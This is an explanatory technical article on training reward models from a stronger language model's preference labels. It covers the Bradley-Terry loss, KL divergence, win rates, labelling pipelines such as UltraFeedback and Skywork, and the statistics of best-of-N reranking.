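# Using a reward model trained on a stronger model's preference labels: reranking, PPO and what each gains

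## What a reward model is and why another model supplies the labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it as a substitute for a judge they cannot consult millions of times. That judge used to be a person, but since 2022 it has often been another language model, usually a more capable one than the model being trained. The stronger model compares pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict its choices. Developers then use the reward model's scores to improve the weaker model.

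The weaker model is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Here the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, so a policy is a language model seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. It begins as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model is the starting point for later training and the reference for measuring how much that training has changed the policy.

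Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a model to imitate example answers has limits, because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Judging which of two answers is better is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A preference pair records that judgement as a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In an example they take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label doesn't show whether this was because of the correct name, the caution or the greater length, so a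 reward model has to learn from thousands of such pairs what the preferred answers have in common.

### How comparisons become scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number. In the standard design that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. The rest of the network keeps what it learned about language. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model with 175 billion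 parameters could be unstable.

The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model's predicted chance that the labeller prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A is the answer that the labeller preferred and B the one it rejected, the loss for that pair is

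loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.31. If it favours B, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual label. Bad predictions therefore affect training more than good ones, and pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

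*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

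A large gap means that the labeller would choose A very consistently, which could be because A is far better or because A is slightly better in a way that is easy to spot.

### KL divergence and win rate

Almost every experiment with reward models measures how much training has changed the policy and whether the change was an improvement.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the SFT model's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the SFT model's. For example, if a prompt has two possible answers and the SFT model gives each 50%, a policy that also gives each 50% has a KL divergence of 0. A policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that always produces the same answer has a divergence of 0.69.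 Real answers are hundreds of tokens long and the differences add up over the tokens, so real values can be much larger.

KL divergence matters because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it saw in training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reduced the reward by a penalty based on the policy's KL divergence from the original model. This kept the policy within the range where the scores were valid and kept its answers varied. In one task, human raters judged only the style of a story's continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

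Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. At 50%, the judge prefers each model equally often. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison model and the judge. Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared their models with a 175-billion-parameter SFT model and used human judges; many later studies use a language model as the judge. Win rate also ignores how much better the preferred answer is, and it can rise because of traits nobody wanted. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, but the trained policy's summaries were also longer, averaging 164 characters against 132. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate fell to 59%. The correction is rough, but it suggests that over half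 of the lead above 50% was associated with length.

### From human labels to model labels

Reward models in their current form began with games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks whose reward was hard to write down, such as a backflip. Having a person score everything the system did would have taken far too long, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. So they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, trained a reward model on the answers and used it to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough for the backflip.

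Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later, using 5,000 human comparisons for a change of writing style and 60,000 for summarisation. The summarisation policy mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. InstructGPT then established the sequence that most later work follows: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

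At the end of 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al.) replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The policy produced two answers to each prompt, and the language model chose the better one according to a principle drawn at random from 16 short harmlessness principles the researchers had written. This gave 182,831 comparisons. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combination and used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. They called this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

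Crowdworkers judged the new models more harmless than models that had learned from human harm labels. The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, because they had rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection. This mismatch is also a decent argument for AI feedback, because Anthropic could rewrite the principles in an afternoon when it changed its mind about evasiveness, which it could not do with a human dataset.

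The labeller in Constitutional AI was one of Anthropic's own models and no stronger than the policy. Stronger outside labellers became common in 2023, when researchers began to release datasets such as UltraFeedback, with judgements from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. These datasets let anyone train a reward model on a leading model's preferences without hiring annotators. Lee and colleagues did something similar inside Google, using the large version of PaLM 2 to label preferences for the extra-small one. They note that training a reward model on such labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of a large model's abilities into a smaller one.

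### What model labels buy

One reason to use a model's labels is that they cost much less than human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 comparison cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. Lambert's figures for 2026 are less than one cent for a model comparison and a dollar or more for a human one. Model labels are also quick to redo, and in Lee and colleagues' study they were good enough to replace human labels. People preferred the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model 73% of the time, and the policy trained on model labels 71% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

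*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic preference data by budget rather than by number of examples. It prices a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one, including both the conversation and its label, at one or two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or, for helpfulness, roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both, up to $1,000. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, on helpfulness, for two of the three models.

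This is strong evidence for starting with model labels, but it is mostly evidence about quantity, since a few hundred examples are too few to teach a model much. The synthetic results also stopped improving after a few hundred dollars, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped. (The study used DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so it bears on the labels and not on the ways of using a reward model.)

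Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is the reverse. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but such disagreements partly cancel out over many labels. A single model's biases recur in every label, so they do not cancel out. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first, but notes that companies still treat good human data as a major advantage.

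### Writing, comparing and judging

A strong model can help train or evaluate a weaker one in several ways, and studies often combine them. It can write answers for the weaker model to imitate through supervised fine-tuning. It can compare answers, including the weaker model's own, to supply labels for a reward model. It can also judge the finished policy's answers to produce the win rate. Banerjee and colleagues used a different model for each task: an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant wrote the conversations and answers, Qwen-3-32B compared the answers, and gpt-oss-20b judged the results.

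If the strong model also wrote the training answers, an improvement may come mostly from copying its text rather than from learning its preferences. If the same model both labels and judges, the policy may win partly because it has learned that model's preferences. Lambert cites findings that language models favour their own answers over others'. Human labels raise the same difficulty, and Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers who had.

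Although the strong model is a cheap labeller and could score every answer itself, developers still train a reward model, usually because there are so many answers to score. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs scored two million answers, using a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human comparisons. A small reward model can score that many without a call to a large model for each one. Reward models are most useful where no program can check the answer. For mathematics and code, developers now often reward verified correctness directly, and Lambert describes preference training as one part of a larger process that includes such rewards.

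Once trained, the reward model has three main uses. In reranking, or best-of-N, the policy generates several answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. In expert iteration, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers collect those top-scoring answers and fine-tune the policy on them. In reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, the policy generates answers during training and the scores directly determine which ones become more likely. Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, so it requires extra computation on every prompt, while the two training methods do the extra computation once, in advance.

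## From the stronger model's judgements to a trained reward model

To turn a stronger model's judgements into a reward model, developers choose prompts, sample several answers to each, have the stronger model judge them, convert its judgements into training targets and fit a network to those targets. UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 in 2023, is a good example because its creators published the whole process. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes both the dataset and UltraRM, the reward model trained on it.

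### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Around 40,000 came from three collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. The rest came from FLAN, a large set of language tasks; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. They did not set out to include safety conversations, so a reward model can learn little from UltraFeedback about when to refuse a request.

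The answers came from a pool of 17 models that ranged from Pythia-12B, a weak open model, to GPT-4. Four models drawn at random answered each instruction, which gave 255,864 answers in total. If all the good answers had come from GPT-4, a reward model could have predicted the labels by recognising GPT-4's style. The researchers therefore included several sizes of the same model series, so that answers in a similar style would differ in quality. They gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, to vary the answers further.

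### Asking the labeller

A labeller can rate answers or compare them. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant and contained all four answers to the instruction, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to write a reason for each score. Separately, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave one overall score.

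Lee and colleagues used direct comparisons in their Google study. Their prompt contained the text, two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, and an ending for the labeller to complete with the number of the better answer. The researchers took the probabilities the labeller gave to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. This produced a soft label, such as 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, rather than a single choice.

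Language models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for PaLM 2 Small and 56% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small. In these cases the large model nearly always picked the first answer and the two smaller models the second, so a correction that suits one labeller could make another worse.

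The researchers averaged the two results. If the labeller gives answer A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the final label is 60% for A. If the labeller responds only to position, giving 90% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference. Averaging doubles the number of calls to the labeller. Randomising the order needs only one call per pair and stops the bias from favouring one kind of answer across the dataset, but individual labels can still be wrong.

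Asking the labeller to reason before its verdict also helped a little. The labeller explained which answer was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities of the two numbers. Reasoning raised agreement with human preferences from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, where adding a detailed definition of a good summary brought it to 78.0%. On harmlessness, two worked examples in the prompt raised agreement more than reasoning did, but worked examples reduced agreement on the other two tasks. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts made the summary labels worse. These effects were hard to predict, so developers probably still need a few thousand human-labelled pairs to choose a prompt, even if the model labels everything else.

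The labeller's 78% agreement with human raters is slightly higher than the 73 to 77% agreement between people on the same summarisation data. The comparison somewhat favours the labeller, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Small differences in agreement can still matter. When the researchers trained one policy with labels from the simplest prompt (76.1% agreement) and another with labels from the best prompt (78.0%), people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. This is a large effect for a two-point difference, but it comes from a single pair of policies.

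### From judgements to training targets

Ratings have to be converted into preferences before the standard loss can use them. For UltraRM, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four aspect scores and treated the answer with the higher average as the preferred one. Four answers can form six pairs. The dataset yielded 340,025 pairs, slightly below the maximum, presumably because tied answers give no preference.

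A plain preference label treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. Soft labels keep the difference. If p is the labeller's probability that A is better and d is the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) between the reward model's scores, the loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

This is the earlier loss averaged over the two possible labels, and it is smallest when σ(d) = p. The best gap is therefore about 0.41 for p = 0.6 and about 2.9 for p = 0.95, while a label of 50% pulls the two scores together. A hard label corresponds to p = 1, where the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart even if the labeller barely preferred A. Soft labels depend on the labeller's confidence being accurate. If the labeller is confidently wrong, the reward model learns a large gap in the wrong direction.

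Developers can also give unreliable pairs less weight. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how typical each answer is of the output of the model that wrote it. With PPO, this raised the average score GPT-4o gave the policy by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 100, across three models and three datasets. The gains are consistent but too small to make this a priority.

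Developers who sample many answers often ask the labeller only for the best of N and pair it with the worst or a random one, which skips most of the possible pairs. A larger N gives a better winner, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it does not always give better training data. As N grows, the typical pair has a wider quality gap and is easier to learn from. But the winners all come from the top of the range, so comparisons between middling answers become rare and the reward model has less evidence for ranking them. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main cost.

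### Fitting the reward model and checking its accuracy

UltraRM started from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Cui and colleagues trained one version on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three public datasets of human preferences. A third version also included the human data but used GPT-4's overall score instead of the averaged aspect scores. They then measured how often each version gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

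| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback alone | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| With human data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| With human data, overall score | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

Human data raised UltraRM's average by about four points, but almost all of that gain came on the three datasets whose training examples the researchers had added. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers that no version of UltraRM had trained on, GPT-4's labels alone did just as well. So UltraRM mostly learned from the human data what the raters behind those three datasets liked.

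The overall score did about three points worse on WebGPT. Separate aspects may be easier to judge than overall quality. But GPT-4 also saw all four answers together when it rated the aspects and only one at a time when it gave the overall score, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Cui and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgements directly. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets, and could call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, where chance would give 33%. The students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote more often, 68.6% of the time, as one would expect if many of the disagreements came from individual taste or carelessness, which a vote partly removes. GPT-4 was less dependable on reasoning problems, where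 an expert who worked out the correct answers found a pattern of wins, ties and losses much closer to the students' than to GPT-4's.

The choice of starting model matters as well as the labels. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models to compare starting models, data and settings. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Reward models trained from Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at mathematics, did better on the mathematics questions than those trained from Llama models with 70 billion parameters. For every starting model, combining two preference datasets worked better than using either one alone. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

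UltraRM was accurate enough that Cui and colleagues could use it to improve a 13-billion-parameter chat model, both by reranking the model's answers and by training the model with PPO.

### Model labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues ran what is still the most careful test of model labels against human ones, although the models they used date from 2023. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large. They then used each to train a policy from the same SFT model with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Three people judged each set of answers.

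On summaries, the human-label and model-label policies beat the SFT model at nearly the same rate, and when people compared the two directly, each won half the time. For helpful dialogue, people preferred the human-label policy to the SFT model 64% of the time and the model-label policy to the SFT model 63% of the time. For harmless dialogue, people judged each answer separately and rated 88% of the model-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the SFT model. Adding model labels to human labels for summaries brought no improvement over human labels alone.

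The labeller in these experiments was much larger than the policy. To find out how much that mattered, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the larger labeller. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and both figures were 59% after correction for length.

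This is surprising, because the small labeller agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, against 78.0% for the large one. Many of its errors probably came from position bias, which the averaging turned into weak labels instead of wrong ones, and the reward model probably smoothed out much of the remaining noise over tens of thousands of pairs. A stronger labeller should matter more on tasks where the weak one makes the same mistake every time, such as judging a difficult proof that it can't follow, but short summaries of Reddit posts don't test this.

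### What a smaller reward model loses

A large labeller can write out its reasoning, compare answers with each other and follow instructions about what to value. The reward model takes one answer at a time and outputs a score directly. Its training data leaves out the labeller's explanations, and its criteria are fixed once training ends. It also has to put all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If the labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

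Lee and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. The table shows the share of human preferences that each labeller or reward model predicted correctly.

| Task and labeller | Labeller itself | Reward model trained on its labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
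| Harmless dialogue, PaLM 2 Large | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | – |

The reward model trained on the large labeller's preferences was one to four points less accurate than the labeller. The one trained on the small labeller's preferences was more accurate than its labeller, which is consistent with the idea that training averages out noise. These gaps are only approximate because the researchers tested labellers and reward models on different pairs.

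The table also shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model. Human labels produced the more accurate reward model on every task but never a clearly better policy. This is partly because the test preferences came from the same source as the human training labels. In summarisation, labels from the simplest prompt produced a more accurate reward model than labels from the best prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), yet people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one.

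Later results suggest that the main loss is in step-by-step reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter reward model with large language models on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The reward model averaged 80.0%, well above GPT-4o (59.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8%), two of the models that had helped to label its training data. But o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, averaged 86.2%. It beat the reward model by 14 points on reasoning and 21 on coding, but trailed it by 9 on factual knowledge. A small reward model can therefore learn much of its labellers' knowledge, and even outperform them when the labels combine several sources, but it has difficulty with problems that must be worked through in steps, because it scores each answer in a single pass.

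Lee and colleagues got better summaries without a trained reward model, by having the small labeller score the policy's answers directly during training. However, each score then requires a call to the labeller.

### Labels on other models' answers

A reward model for a particular policy has to rank that policy's own answers, which may be fairly similar, but public datasets mostly contain answers from other models. UltraLM-13B, the chat model that Cui and colleagues later improved with UltraRM, was one of the 17 models in their pool, so it wrote only about one answer in 17. The reward model could learn a lot from the differences between Pythia-12B's and GPT-4's answers and still be poor at picking the better of two UltraLM answers.

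Pukdee and colleagues' theory gives a precise version of this concern. Suppose the preferred answer is the best of N from some source, the rejected answer is another random draw from that source, and the labeller makes no mistakes. If no single answer is very common, their formula for the score that the reward model learns simplifies to roughly

r(x, A) = (N − 1) log F(A) + constant,

where F(A) is the share of the source's answers that are no better than A. The gap between two answers therefore depends on how many of the source's answers fall between them.

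Suppose N = 4 and the training answers came from the policy. If two new answers from the policy are better than 90% and 50% of them, the gap between their rewards is 3 × log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 1.8, and the reward model gives the better answer an 85% chance of winning. If the training answers instead came from a mixed pool, with many far worse than both answers and many far better, the same two answers might beat 65% and 60% of the pool. The gap would then shrink to 0.24 and the predicted chance to 56%. With unlimited data the reward model would still rank the two answers correctly, but with limited data its errors can easily be larger than a gap that small. Pukdee and colleagues recommend choosing a source that puts many training answers between the ones that matter in use, and their experiments on synthetic and real preferences support this.

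Sampling from the policy itself solves the problem only at first. Lee and colleagues point out that as reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model becomes stale. Developers can periodically label fresh answers and train a new reward model, which takes time but is easier with a model as the labeller than with human contractors.

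Malik and colleagues found a related problem when they used 17 reward models to train one policy with PPO. The gains fell sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. The experiment did not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, so it is only indirect evidence on that point. It does suggest that developers should be careful about using an off-the-shelf reward model. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the finished model.

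### How developers label leading open reward models

The best open reward models of 2025 were not trained on one strong model's labels. Skywork-Reward-V2 came first in Malik and colleagues' ranking with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge (79.5%). Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models.

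In the first of two stages, Liu and colleagues had human annotators check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The annotators could use search engines and language models, for example to check facts or run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. A group of strong language models then labelled these, guided by up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

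The second stage involved no human labelling. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the current reward model agreed with it, and otherwise had the language models judge the pair again. They also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. In an experimental version, they reversed the labels of discarded pairs and trained on those too, which improved the results further.

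Filtering the data mattered more than the number of pairs. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also measured what people and models each contributed in a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain model labelling. These results may be compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that model labels were as good as human ones, because much of the public data already had labels from language models, and labelling it again with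 similar models may add little.

The human advantage also depended heavily on how annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in most human datasets, their filtering added 0.4 points. It added 1.1 points with written guidance for each pair and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and language models. The benefit seems to come mainly from careful checking, and human opinion alone helped little more than a language model's.

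The agreement figures are consistent with this. Language models alone matched the human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without language-model tools matched them on 81% and 76%. Language models with human guidance and similar examples reached 93% and 84%, but this result is somewhat circular because the checked labels came from people who had used language models.

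This checking was slow. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 each, and the whole effort took about nine months. It's unclear how much of this human work developers would still need with the models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for large-scale labelling, and they suggest that using weaker models may explain why model labels alone gave weak results.

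Smaller human datasets also remain in use. *RRC* (2026), a study of how to build rewards for reinforcement learning, trains both standard and generative reward models on HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 human-labelled pairs. The generative models write out a judgement instead of only producing a score.

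## Best-of-N: choosing among sampled answers

The simplest use of a trained reward model is to let it choose among several answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N has three steps:

1. The policy generates N answers to the prompt x independently.
2. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(x, y).
3. The user receives the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-N doesn't change the weights of the policy or the reward model, so developers can change N or swap in a new reward model at any time. They can also rerank answers from a model whose weights they can't access. The policy is as likely to produce a bad answer as before, but the user is less likely to see it. Only the order of the reward model's scores affects which answer is chosen, so their arbitrary zero point doesn't matter.

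### Sampling temperature

Best-of-N only helps if the N answers differ, and sampling temperature is the main way to control how much they differ. At each step, a language model outputs a number, called a logit, for every possible next token. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so all N answers are the same and best-of-16 uses 16 times the compute to produce the same answer as a single sample. If T is too high, the answers vary a lot but most of them contain mistakes.

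Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured this trade-off on mathematics and coding problems. For a given number of samples, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then fell. The peak moved to higher temperatures as the number of samples grew, though it changed little beyond 32. They suggest temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. Because best-of-N needs only one good sample, their automatic method for choosing a temperature sets it 0.1 higher than for majority voting, which returns the most common final answer.

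The best temperature also differs between questions, so mixing several could help. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures and measured how often at least one of K samples was correct. The best possible mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but a single temperature tuned to K recovered much of that gain. A developer who raises N should therefore retune the temperature, but probably doesn't need to mix several.

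Both studies measured correctness, mostly with automatic checks. A somewhat lower temperature may work better when a reward model chooses the answer, because very random sampling produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### What a perfect scorer would gain

Suppose the scorer ranks answers exactly as the final judge would, with no ties. To find how often best-of-N beats an ordinary answer from the same policy, draw N answers for best-of-N and one more for comparison. All N + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The comparison answer is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time:

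win rate = N / (N + 1).

If ties are impossible, the best of N sampled answers beats a single answer from the same policy with probability N/(N+1), as judged by the reward model that chose it. This win rate is 67% for N = 2, 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound when ties are possible. For example, if a policy gives either a good answer or a bad one, each with probability 50%, the win rate can't exceed 75% however large N is, because the comparison answer is also good half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

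The same argument applies to any scorer that is also the judge. Even a reward model that preferred answers with more commas would give best-of-16 a 94% win rate by its own scores. A win rate is evidence of quality only if the judgements come from a different source than the scorer.

### How far best-of-N moves from the policy

Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that users receive, so this distribution has a KL divergence from the original policy. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the policy.

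KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers best-of-N returns, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.83 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It grows slowly because best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample.

The formula is exact if every answer has a different score and no single answer has a noticeable probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. If the most likely answer has probability δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 16 and δ of one in a million, the error is below 0.0005, so the formula is safe to use for long, open-ended answers, but it fails for short ones. In the example with two answers,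 the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.83 at N = 16. Beirami and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 9B on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was well above the true value by N = 20. Graphs that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-N look, if anything, slightly worse than it is.

In their worked examples, best-of-N's win rate was close to the highest that any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. However, it uses samples less efficiently than sampling until an answer scores above a fixed threshold. By their formulas, the threshold method matches best-of-16's 94% win rate with an average of 8.5 samples, at a KL divergence of 2.14 instead of 1.83.

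### What an imperfect scorer gains

Reward models make mistakes, which reduce the gain from choosing the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that the quality of the policy's answers and their scores are jointly normal, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.6. The best score among 16 samples averages 1.77. Since an answer with score s has an average quality of 0.6s, the chosen answer's quality averages 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer.

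| N | Win rate, perfect scorer | KL divergence | Quality gain, perfect scorer | Quality gain, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.41 |

With a scorer that has a correlation of 0.6 with answer quality, choosing from 16 answers is about as good as choosing from four with a perfect scorer. The chosen answer beats an ordinary sample about 79% of the time, compared with 94% when a perfect scorer chooses from 16. A correlation of 0.6 is fairly realistic, because such a scorer puts two random answers in the right order about 70% of the time, and UltraRM agreed with human preferences on 71% of pairs.

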